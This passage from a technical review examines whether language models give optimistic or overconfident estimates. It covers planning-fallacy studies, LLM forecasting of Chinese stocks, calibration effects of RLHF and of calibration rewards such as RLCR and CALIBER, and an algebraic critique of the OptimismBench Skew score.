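Buehler and colleagues also tested observers. They took 41 students who had predicted when they would finish a computer assignment and showed each student's prediction and deadline to three other people. Some of these observers also saw the student's plans, some saw how long the student had taken on similar work, and some saw both.

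| | Average time for the assignment |
|---|---|
| Students' own predictions | 5.5 days |
| Observers' predictions | 8.5 days |
| Actual | 6.8 days |

The observers' predictions were too pessimistic by slightly more than the students' were too optimistic. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's track record while working out their answer, compared with one of the 41 students. Track records don't fully explain this pessimism, because observers who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0 days. They were also much more likely than the students to think about what might go wrong.

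If the argument from text is right, a base model's estimate will depend on who appears to be writing. It will be too short when the prompt reads like the owner's own plan, but it might be pessimistic when the prompt reads like a forum reply from someone who has watched several shops try to sell online. It might also be optimistic when the apparent writer is an outsider with something to sell, such as a web developer bidding for the job. A researcher could test this by giving one base model the same facts about the clothing store twice, once as the owner's plan and once as an outsider's assessment.

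### When the bad news is missing

If its training text covers successes better than failures, a model could also be too optimistic without copying anyone's mistaken plan. Flyvbjerg remarks that "most companies fail and are forgotten", and a business owner who gives up on selling online has little reason to write about it.

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, studied a case where the missing news could be counted. They asked both OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to forecast the share price and earnings per share of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The forecasts were for 31 December 2024, about six months after each model's training data ended.

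ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek. Its price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher on average (12.5% of the average actual price), and its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan per share higher (about two-thirds of average actual earnings). Its price errors were also about 12% larger.

Between mid-2022 and mid-2024, Chinese outlets published an average of 14.6 negative articles about each company, while American outlets published 0.8. The slides for a talk on the study, *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Wang, Cao and Yi, 2026), give the example of a Hubei company that received a regulator's letter about improper revenue recognition and misleading disclosure. Chinese media covered the case heavily, but a search of foreign news found one generic article that mentioned neither the letter nor the violations.

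The optimism could have come from this gap in information or from post-training that made ChatGPT answer more positively. Cao and colleagues ran several tests to tell the two apart. The table shows how far ChatGPT's price forecasts were above DeepSeek's in each test.

| Test | ChatGPT minus DeepSeek, in yuan |
|---|---|
| All Chinese companies | +2.4 |
| Companies whose bad news appeared only in Chinese outlets | about +3.0 |
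| Companies whose good news appeared only in Chinese outlets | about −0.7 |
| Web search switched on for both models | +0.5 |
| Summaries of Chinese news given to both models | −0.8, not significant |
| 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names | −0.2, not significant |

The third row is the hardest to explain by post-training. ChatGPT was the more pessimistic model where the good news was missing, whereas a general habit of giving good news would have made it more optimistic about every company. When the researchers supplied the Chinese news, the gap closed for prices, earnings and the tone of written company descriptions. The gap was smaller for companies listed in both China and the United States, which get more coverage in English, and there was no significant gap for American companies.

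The invented companies rule out only the possibility that a Chinese-sounding name makes ChatGPT alone more optimistic. Every row of the table gives the difference between two post-trained assistants, so if post-training had made both equally optimistic, none of the tests would detect it.

The average forecasts hint that both models shared some optimism that Chinese news didn't remove. Earnings forecasts averaged 0.97 yuan per share across the two models, with a gap of 0.40 between them, so DeepSeek averaged about 0.77 and ChatGPT about 1.17. Actual earnings averaged about 0.59. Supplying the news brought ChatGPT's forecasts down to DeepSeek's level, which was still roughly 30% too high. DeepSeek's price forecasts, however, were almost exactly right on average. All the forecasts were for a single date, and a few extreme companies may dominate the earnings figures, so this is only weak evidence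 of shared optimism.

Wang and colleagues report that the added news changed DeepSeek's price forecasts by an average of 0.002 yuan, with a standard error of 0.002. They take this to mean that DeepSeek already had the information, but the result needs checking. Two years of news summaries would normally move individual forecasts up and down, even if the average stayed the same. Cao and colleagues report that asking the same question a week later gave forecasts with a correlation above 0.95. At exactly 0.95, repeating the questions with no news at all would produce a standard error of about 0.07, far above the reported 0.002. DeepSeek's forecasts must have hardly moved for any company, which is odd for a model given so much new text. The claim that DeepSeek already had the news depends on this result, but ChatGPT's large response does not.

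### Did models learn forecasters' mistakes?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for a direct link between models' errors and people's errors. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. All three overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. This is over-claiming but not necessarily optimism, since "yes" might mean a bad outcome, such as a war, or a good one, such as a cure.

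Spiro then sorted questions into five topics and compared the models' average error on each topic with human forecasters' average error before ChatGPT was released. The correlation was 0.87. He concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

The design can't support that conclusion, and Spiro calls the result suggestive. The correlation is based on only five topics and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). It also depends heavily on the technology questions, where people and models both overestimated by 25 points. Across the other four topics, the correlation falls to 0.55.

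The way he calculated the errors also creates some of the resemblance. For each topic, the two average errors are

$$\text{model bias}=\bar p_{\text{model}}-\bar y,\qquad \text{human bias}=\bar p_{\text{human}}-\bar y$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of events that happened. Both formulas subtract the same outcomes. Only 16 of the technology questions date from before ChatGPT. If one more of those events had failed to happen by chance, both biases on those questions would have risen by about six points, even if people and models had nothing else in common. Measuring the models' bias on one half of the questions and the human bias on the other half would remove this problem.

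Even a solid correlation wouldn't show what caused the models' errors. People and models might overestimate technology for the same reasons, or an unusual run of events might have made both wrong. Spiro also lists training on human feedback as a possible reason the three models resemble one another. He tested no base models, so he couldn't tell whether the resemblance came from that or from shared training text.

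### The missing base models

None of the evidence in this section compares a pretrained checkpoint with the assistant made from it. The planning studies tested people, and the studies of Chinese companies and Metaculus questions tested finished assistants. Together they make a good case that optimistic text or missing bad news could be enough to produce optimistic estimates. But showing that a checkpoint is as optimistic as its assistant would require testing matched pairs of the two.

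Even if a recent base model turned out to be optimistic, it could have picked up the habit from earlier models that got it through preference tuning. The web now contains plans written by assistants, and some base models, like Olmo 3, were trained on instruction data. Older checkpoints, trained on text from before chatbots were common, would give a cleaner test of where the optimism comes from.

Some of a model's optimism can also come from pretraining and some from preference tuning. Suppose the base model in the thesis example estimates 38 days and its preference-tuned version estimates 34, when the real figure is 55.5. Preference tuning added 4 days of error, but the base model's estimate was already 17.5 days short, so switching to the base model would leave most of the error in place.

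## The case that post-training can make estimates more realistic

A base model that has learned to repeat planned dates needs to learn how projects turned out before it can correct them, and reading more plans will not teach it that. Post-training can, because developers choose what to reward. If they reward estimates for matching outcomes, the assistant should learn to give realistic ones, though a reward model that favours stated confidence will teach it to state more confidence instead. On this view, the label "preference-tuned" doesn't tell us which way a model's estimates moved. That would help explain why, in tests on matched pairs discussed later, tuning shifted Qwen and Llama models in opposite directions.

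### Mixed results from 2023

After OpenAI published its GPT-4 calibration plots, researchers began citing them as evidence that RLHF harms calibration. But the plots compared the pretrained model with the finished one, so they couldn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained Meta's LLaMA-7B to separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning. They measured its calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU, and found that most of the loss in calibration came from instruction tuning. Training on Alpaca, a set of requests and replies generated by an OpenAI model, hurt calibration more than training on an equal-sized sample of OpenAssistant conversations, which volunteers wrote. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the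 model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, though further passes reversed the gain. Zhu and colleagues suspect that variety matters, because Alpaca's replies are much more alike than OpenAssistant's.

RLHF on top of the Alpaca model added no significant calibration error over three passes. However, GPT-4 ranked the replies in place of human raters, and the researchers ran the RLHF step with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. LoRA also prevented much of the harm from instruction tuning in the same study. RLHF may have looked harmless because LoRA limited how far training could change the model.

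Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) found in *SuperHF* that RLHF improved or worsened calibration depending on the model it started from. They compared it with their own method, SuperHF, which has the model write a batch of replies, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and trains on that reply with the ordinary next-token loss. Both methods penalize the model for drifting from its starting version. The table gives the mean squared distance between each model's calibration curve on MMLU and a perfect one.

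| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, pretrained | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

Taking square roots gives a typical gap in percentage points. RLHF reduced this gap from 14.6 to 12.7 when training started from the pretrained model, but raised it from 9.0 to 10.1 when it started from the instruction-tuned one. Both changes are small and come from a single 7-billion-parameter model. The improvement is also weak evidence about preference tuning, because RLHF from the pretrained model did not significantly raise the reward, so the model had hardly learned the preferences.

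The second row is more informative because RLHF and SuperHF used the same reward model, yet RLHF made calibration slightly worse and SuperHF improved it. The effect must therefore depend on the training method as well as the reward. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss in SuperHF protected calibration, though they didn't test this separately.

### Written percentages can be better than sampled answers

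All of these measurements used the probabilities that models assign to tokens. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether RLHF models are better calibrated when they state their confidence in writing. They gave ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Token probabilities weren't available for most of these models, so the researchers compared the written estimates with estimates based on sampling ten answers to each question.

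GPT-4's written confidence had a calibration error of 0.024 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.078 for confidence estimated from its sampled answers. On SciQ the two errors were close, at 0.201 and 0.219, but the error for written confidence fell to 0.056 when the researchers asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

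The advantage did not hold in every case. On SciQ, Claude 1's written confidence with a single guess was worse than its sampled confidence, and Llama 2's results were mixed. Even with four guesses, GPT-4's error on TruthfulQA was 0.198, or about 20 percentage points.

Tian and colleagues also confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities. A tuned model can therefore write fairly sensible percentages even if its token probabilities are poorly calibrated. But they didn't ask base models for written percentages, so they couldn't tell whether post-training had improved that skill.

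### A reward for honest confidence

Developers can also reward honest confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

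$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The first term is the usual reward for a correct answer, and the second is a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(p-q)^2$$

Suppose $p$ is 60%. A model that states 60% gets an average reward of 0.36. It gets 0.27 if it states either 30% or 90%, and 0.20 if it states 100%. With the usual reward alone, it would get 0.60 whatever confidence it stated, so training would do nothing to keep the stated confidence accurate.

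The formula also rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If the model states its true chance of being correct, $p$, its expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one also makes wrong answers the better choice in some cases. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated with 60% confidence, would earn an expected 0.60 minus a penalty of 0.67, which is less than the zero available for a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward works because the Brier penalty has an upper limit.

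They trained the pretrained checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also trained a copy with the usual reward for correctness. The last two columns show averages over six tests that were not part of the training.

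| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

This is one of the few comparisons that start from a pretrained checkpoint, and that checkpoint did worst on HotpotQA. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 93%. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated, because they measured calibration by sampling short answers. Here the model had to write a percentage after reasoning, and it followed instructions so poorly that the researchers sometimes had to supply the start of the sentence. Evidently, a base model whose sampled answers are well calibrated won't necessarily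 write well-calibrated percentages.

The usual reward seems to reduce the error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose. The model's Brier score there was also 0.37, the same as it would get by assigning 100% confidence to every answer.

RLCR's improvement is real but smaller than its calibration error of 0.03 suggests. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. The RLCR model therefore learned mostly how often it is right overall, and less about which answers to doubt.

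The reward reduced error more than the instructions to analyse uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave the model trained on correctness the same instructions, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it didn't write such an analysis.

### Successors in 2026

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence twice. Before it starts reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, the target is 75%. After answering, the model estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. The first target resembles Kahneman and Tversky's advice to ask how similar projects usually turn out.

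The table shows the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, measured on the estimates it made after answering. The starting checkpoint had already learned the answer format, so it isn't a pretrained model.

| Training | Mathematics | GPQA (science) | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| Usual correctness reward | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
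| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |

The mathematics figures may make the methods look slightly better than they are, because Finlay and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its calibration on the same test questions. The other three columns don't have this problem. At 30 billion parameters, CALIBER and RLCR scored almost the same on mathematics (0.022 and 0.029), but CALIBER still did better on the other tests.

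The study's results are less encouraging for estimates made before the work, as project estimates must be. In one of the rival methods, the model stated its confidence only before reasoning. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method had an excellent calibration error of 0.023 on mathematics, but its score for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. The model had learned its average success rate but almost nothing about which problems it would get right.

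In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why stated confidence is hard to train. They sampled answers to mathematics problems from three finished reasoning models, including a version of Olmo 3. The models' stated confidence clustered on a few high values, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of replies gave a figure below 50%.

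Reinforcement learning has trouble breaking this habit because it learns only from replies the model produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the pressure on any confidence value is limited by how often the model writes it. If "30%" appears in one reply in a thousand, the pressure towards it can be at most 0.1% of the gap between the best and worst possible rewards. When they applied RLCR to one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the calibration error fell, but the confidence figures got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

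To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to use the whole scale. They have the model attempt each question 50 times and set the target for each reply halfway between the overall success rate and that reply's own result. If 30 attempts succeed, correct replies get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They report that this step improved all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, across 16 tests, while accuracy stayed about the same.

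### Repairing a model after preference tuning

A developer who has only the finished assistant can still train it further. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models, already trained with DPO or RLHF, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The simpler of their two methods applies pretraining's logarithmic penalty to the probability the model gives the correct letter, so training rewards calibration again.

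Fine-tuning reduced the calibration error of the token probabilities from between 14 and 20 percentage points to between 2 and 7 on new questions from the same sources. Adjusting the temperature, which takes much less computation, reduced it to between 6 and 11. On a science test from a different source, fine-tuning was clearly better than the temperature adjustment for two models, about equal for one and worse for the other. The fine-tuned models did about as well as before when other models judged their replies, so improving calibration didn't require losing the benefits of preference tuning.

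A second method, which also trained the models on the text of the questions, raised a Tülu model's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left its calibration error at 9 points, compared with 2 for the simpler method.

### Rewarding forecasts by what happened

The same approach extends to forecasts by checking whether the event happened instead of whether the answer was correct. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues proposed outcome-based reinforcement learning for predicting the future. The standard version of the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the average for the same question, then divides by the spread of the rewards. A wildly overconfident reply widens that spread, which reduces its own penalty. Turtel and colleagues left out the division, which keeps the penalty at full size, and Damani and colleagues adopted this change.

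Training on outcomes could in principle remove optimism wherever it came from. Suppose a model has read so many hopeful plans that it gives every online shop a 70% chance of success, when only 40% succeed. Its average Brier penalty is

$$0.4\,(1-0.7)^2+0.6\,(0.7)^2=0.33$$

Lowering every forecast to 40% would reduce the penalty to 0.24, so training pushes the forecasts down. Neither more pretraining on the same plans nor a temperature adjustment would bring them to 40%.

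### From checkable answers to open-ended plans

Critics can accept all of these results and still doubt that they will help someone planning an online shop. RLCR, CALIBER and the other methods are experimental and were tested on models with at most 30 billion parameters. A developer who used one would also have to make sure later preference tuning didn't undo its effect.

The benefits carry over only partly to unfamiliar questions. RLCR's calibration error was seven times as high on the six other tests as on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, the 7-billion-parameter CALIBER model was right 5% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 35%. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%, which is overconfident. All of these tests used short questions with known answers, which are much closer to the training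 tasks than a project plan is.

Calibrated confidence doesn't make a schedule realistic either. An assistant could propose six weeks for the shop, say that it is 30% sure and be perfectly calibrated, but the owner might still plan on six weeks. To correct the schedule, developers would have to reward the accuracy of the duration itself. For example, they could penalize the squared logarithm of the ratio of estimated to actual time. If six and twelve weeks were equally likely, the best estimate under this penalty would be their geometric mean, about 8.5 weeks. None of the training studies described here tried this.

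Developers would also need records of how long projects took. A program can check a mathematics answer at once, but the shop may take months, and its owner may change the plan or give up. Abandoned projects have no completion date, which is why Buehler and colleagues had to leave four students out of their averages. If developers trained only on finished projects, the reward would favor estimates that are too short.

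## Do tuned models lean towards good outcomes? Tests on matched pairs

A researcher can tell which checkpoint of a matched pair is more optimistic without knowing how any project turned out. The largest attempt so far, *OptimismBench*, covers eleven pairs. Its main result, that post-training makes some model families more optimistic and others less, depends on a score that does not measure optimism.

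### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 scenarios, ten each on everyday life, study, work projects, business (including the clothing store), public policy and health habits. None includes a base rate, and a reasonable person could answer anywhere from 20% to 80%.

The model reads a description of the store and estimates the probability that the online channel becomes profitable. Separately, it estimates the probability that the channel does not, from the same description. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 100 with a sentence or two of reasoning, in JSON format. The model also receives about 1,000 tokens of instructions to act as an outside observer and ignore whether the outcome would be welcome.

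With $s^+$ for the answer about success and $s^-$ for the answer about failure, the score for a scenario is

$$\text{Skew}=s^+-(100-s^-)$$

A model that gives a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure has a Skew of zero. If it answers 60% and 50%, its Skew is +10, because the failure answer implies a 50% chance of success, ten points below the success answer. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They average the scores over the scenarios, with ten runs per question for most models. They leave out answers of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals to commit.

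They first tested 16 finished assistants. Fourteen had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative scores. In a separate set of questions that stated the probability, such as a 25% admission rate, every model repeated the figure and scored zero. Across six languages, scores varied about five times as much between models as between languages for the same model.

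### Eleven pairs, two directions

The finished assistants differ in everything from training text to safety policy, so Cho and Koshiyama turned to matched pairs to isolate post-training.

| Model | Usable base replies | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | at least 91% | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | at least 91% | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | at least 91% | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
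| Qwen3-8B | at least 91% | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | at least 91% | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | at least 91% | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | at least 91% | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58–63% | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58–63% | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | at least 99% | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11% | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

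All five Qwen pairs shifted down and all four Llama pairs shifted up. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of the bias and that the direction depends on the model family. They suggest that Qwen's post-training rewards truthfulness while Llama's rewards helpfulness, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

Post-training brought the score closer to zero in three of the five Qwen pairs, although their summary describes the bias as compressed in all five. Qwen3-4B went from almost exactly zero to −15.5, and Qwen3-1.7B, which was already negative, fell further.

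Cho and Koshiyama also calculate that if each pair were a coin toss, the chance of five shifts in the same direction would be 1 in 32, and the chance of four would be 1 in 16. But models in the same family share training data and methods, so the results from the four sizes of Qwen3 are closer to one observation than to four independent ones.

The Mistral row is based on very little data. With 60 scenarios, two questions and ten runs, each checkpoint should give 1,200 answers, but the base version of Mistral Small gave only about 130 usable ones, roughly one per question instead of ten. The two Llama 3.1 base models lost around 40% of their answers. Cho and Koshiyama report that these were formatting failures, unrelated to whether the question was about success or failure. That makes a large distortion less likely, though writing better prompts for base models would be safer than dropping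 the replies.

### What the score measures

The analysis from here to the end of the proposed repair is original and does not come from Cho and Koshiyama's paper. It starts by removing the brackets from their formula:

$$\text{Skew}=s^++s^--100$$

The score now treats the two answers the same way, so swapping them doesn't change it. Suppose the base model gives the online shop a 45% chance of success and a 65% chance of failure, while the assistant gives it 65% and 45%. The assistant's estimates are far more optimistic, but both models have a Skew of +10.

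To see what the score does pick up, let $q$ be the true chance of success, $o$ the model's optimism and $a$ its over-claiming, all in percentage points. Optimism raises the success answer and lowers the failure answer, while over-claiming raises both:

$$s^+=q+o+a,\qquad s^-=(100-q)-o+a$$

This makes no assumption about how models work, because any two answers can be split this way. Adding them gives

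$$\text{Skew}=(q+o+a)+(100-q-o+a)-100=2a$$

The Skew depends on neither the true chance nor the optimism. In the example, if the shop's true chance is 40%, both models over-claim by 5 points. The base model's optimism is zero and the assistant's is 20 points, but the Skew does not reflect this difference.

A model that answers 80 and 20 therefore scores zero however bad the shop's prospects are, and so does one that answers 99 and 1. The paper's own examples have the same problem. In the abstract, a model rates a startup's success at 70% and its failure at 15%, which gives a Skew of −15 and would count as pessimistic. In another example, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing. Cho and Koshiyama calculate a Skew of −8 and call the response pessimistic, although most students would see those estimates as good news.

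Skew in the table of matched pairs can also be read as a measure of over-claiming, because the average of a model's answers to both kinds of question is 50 plus half its Skew. Post-training raised that average from about 33 to about 54 for Llama-3.2-1B. For Gemma-2-2b, it rose from about 41 to 68, which means the assistant gave outcomes and their opposites an average probability of 68%. Post-training lowered the average in the Qwen3 models.

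A base model that didn't understand the questions could also produce a large score. If it wrote "33" every time, its Skew would be −34, almost exactly what the smallest Llama base model scored. The score alone doesn't show whether that model was pessimistic or ignoring the questions. Ignoring the questions is most plausible in models with only one or two billion parameters, such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1B, which have the biggest changes in the table.

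### The good and bad answers reported separately

Cho and Koshiyama report separate average answers about good and bad outcomes for six of the finished assistants, based on a pilot with five runs. Subtracting the average for bad outcomes from the average for good ones removes over-claiming. Halving the difference and adding 50 then gives the average chance of a good outcome that the model's answers imply.

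| Assistant | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Skew | Implied chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The paper classes Haiku 4.5 as optimistic, even though the model rates bad outcomes as more likely than good ones. Its implied chance of a good outcome is slightly lower than that of Sonnet 4.6, which the paper classes as pessimistic. The Skews in the table differ by up to 21 points, but the implied chances differ by at most 5, and differences of about a point may be noise.

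Cho and Koshiyama come close to noticing the problem. They define classical optimism as an average above 50 for good outcomes and below 50 for bad ones, and pessimism as the reverse. None of the six assistants is optimistic by this definition, and Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 are pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflating both answers, not to "directional optimism", but still list it among the optimistic models. They don't apply the same check to the eleven pairs.

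We can use the last column to rank the assistants by optimism, but not to tell whether any of them is too optimistic, because nobody knows the true average chance in these invented scenarios. All six would be too optimistic if it were 40% and too pessimistic if it were 55%.

Over-claiming still matters to someone who asks only one question. An owner who asks how likely the shop is to succeed gets $q+o+a$, so 10 points of over-claiming mislead her as much as 10 points of optimism. But if she asks how likely the shop is to fail, over-claiming makes the answer too gloomy.

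### Why the robustness tests don't help

Cho and Koshiyama ran several tests to check that the bias was not just an effect of wording. A score that does not depend on optimism will pass most of these tests automatically.

In one test, a sentence of good or bad news was added to each scenario, for example that a student had already answered several practice questions correctly. The good-news and bad-news versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet 4.6, but the sign of each model's Skew stayed the same. This is as expected from the algebra, because good news raises the success answer and lowers the failure answer, leaving their sum unchanged.

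In another test, GPT-5.4 was warned that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which Cho and Koshiyama take as evidence that the bias is too deep for a warning to correct. However, a model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its success answers and raise its failure answers by the same amount, which would leave Skew unchanged.

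To test whether sycophancy was the cause, Cho and Koshiyama changed the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you" or a close friend asking for advice. The score moved by less than two points in the two models tested, so they rule out sycophancy. But flattery that adds 10 points to the success answer and takes 10 from the failure answer would also leave the score unchanged. The user doesn't express a belief or hope in any of the three versions, so the model has little to agree with. The standard instructions also say that every scenario concerns third parties, which would weaken the "you" version if they stayed in place. And both models had already been post-trained, so the test couldn't show whether post-training had changed their sycophancy.

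The positive scores could even come from a simpler form of agreement, a tendency to say yes to whatever a question proposes. A model with this tendency will give high numbers to both success and failure. Cho and Koshiyama write that asking both questions separates optimism from this tendency, but Skew adds together the bias it causes in the two answers. The overestimates of "yes" that Spiro found on Metaculus questions seem to reflect the same tendency.

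The same confusion affects a pilot in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Llama 3.3 70B scored −69.6, which the paper describes as caution. Its two ratings must have totalled about 30 out of 200, so it supported both options only weakly. A cautious adviser who rated acting at 0 and holding back at 100 would score 0.

Finally, Cho and Koshiyama used the models' answers to choose the scenarios. They flagged a scenario for review if its two answers, on average, added up to more than 20 points above or below 100, and they replaced scenarios on which models agreed too closely. The first filter tends to shrink the average score, and the second tends to widen the differences between models. Neither obviously favours one checkpoint of a pair over the other, but the size of the scores depends partly on these choices.

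### A repair that needs only the existing answers

Subtracting the answers, where Skew adds them, keeps the optimism and removes the over-claiming:

$$\frac{s^+-s^-}{2}=q+o-50$$

The true chance $q$ is still there, but it is the same for both checkpoints if they answer about the same scenarios. Subtracting the base model's value from the assistant's therefore leaves

$$\left(\frac{s^+-s^-}{2}\right)_{\text{chat}}-\left(\frac{s^+-s^-}{2}\right)_{\text{base}}=o_{\text{chat}}-o_{\text{base}}$$

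In the shop example, the base model's answers of 45 and 65 give −10, and the assistant's answers of 65 and 45 give +10. The 20-point difference matches the assistant's extra optimism.

The comparison needs usable answers to both questions from both checkpoints. If a base model's answers were missing mainly for risky projects, the $q$ terms would no longer cancel. Answers of exactly 50 should stay in, because removing them from only one checkpoint would change the mix of scenarios. The repaired score can also mislead if a model doesn't understand the question. A base model that always wrote 33 would score zero, the same as if it had given every shop an even chance. If its assistant gave realistic forecasts for mostly promising projects, the change would look like added optimism. A researcher would first need to check that the base model's answers differ sensibly between strong and weak projects.

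The repaired score can be computed from the original answers, so no new experiment is necessary. Cho and Koshiyama say they have released all the responses, but in early August 2026, a few days after publication, their paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, listed no dataset. The paper reports only the Skew for the eleven pairs, and Skew can't be converted into the repaired score. The pairs therefore show that post-training changes over-claiming, in a direction that differs between families, but it is still unknown whether post-training also changes optimism in any of the eleven.

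### Replies to investors on Reddit

Another way to avoid the problem is to offer both outcomes in a single question. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025) did this in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* when they studied the tone of written replies to investors. They collected posts written between 2013 and 2022 on r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where amateur investors discuss individual shares. Each post made a case about one listed company.

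A tuned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, replied to 28,922 of these posts. The prompt was to write a natural reply, as if taking part in the discussion. The matched base model, Mistral-7B, replied to the same posts. For comparison, 15,206 of the posts had at least one direct reply from a person.

Balasubramaniam and colleagues scored each reply by showing it, along with the post, to a language model they call the probe. They asked it whether the share was more likely to rise (A) or fall (B) in the short run. The score is the token probability of A, rescaled so that A and B add up to one. For example, if the model's raw output (logit) for A is 2 higher than for B, the score is 0.88. They ran every comparison twice, once with the tuned Mistral as the probe and once with the base model.

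With the tuned probe, adding the assistant's reply to a post raised the score by 0.03 on average, while adding a human reply lowered it by 0.23, a gap of 0.26. When the assistant was told that it was a professional investor, 86% of this gap remained.

Most of that gap comes from the human replies, which lowered the score far more than the assistant's replies raised it. On the base probe, the same human replies raised the probability of a rise by about 0.07 and the assistant's raised it by about 0.17, a gap of 0.11. The size of the gap means little because the two probes' scores for the human replies have opposite signs, but both probes score the assistant's replies as more hopeful.

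### Agreement or optimism?

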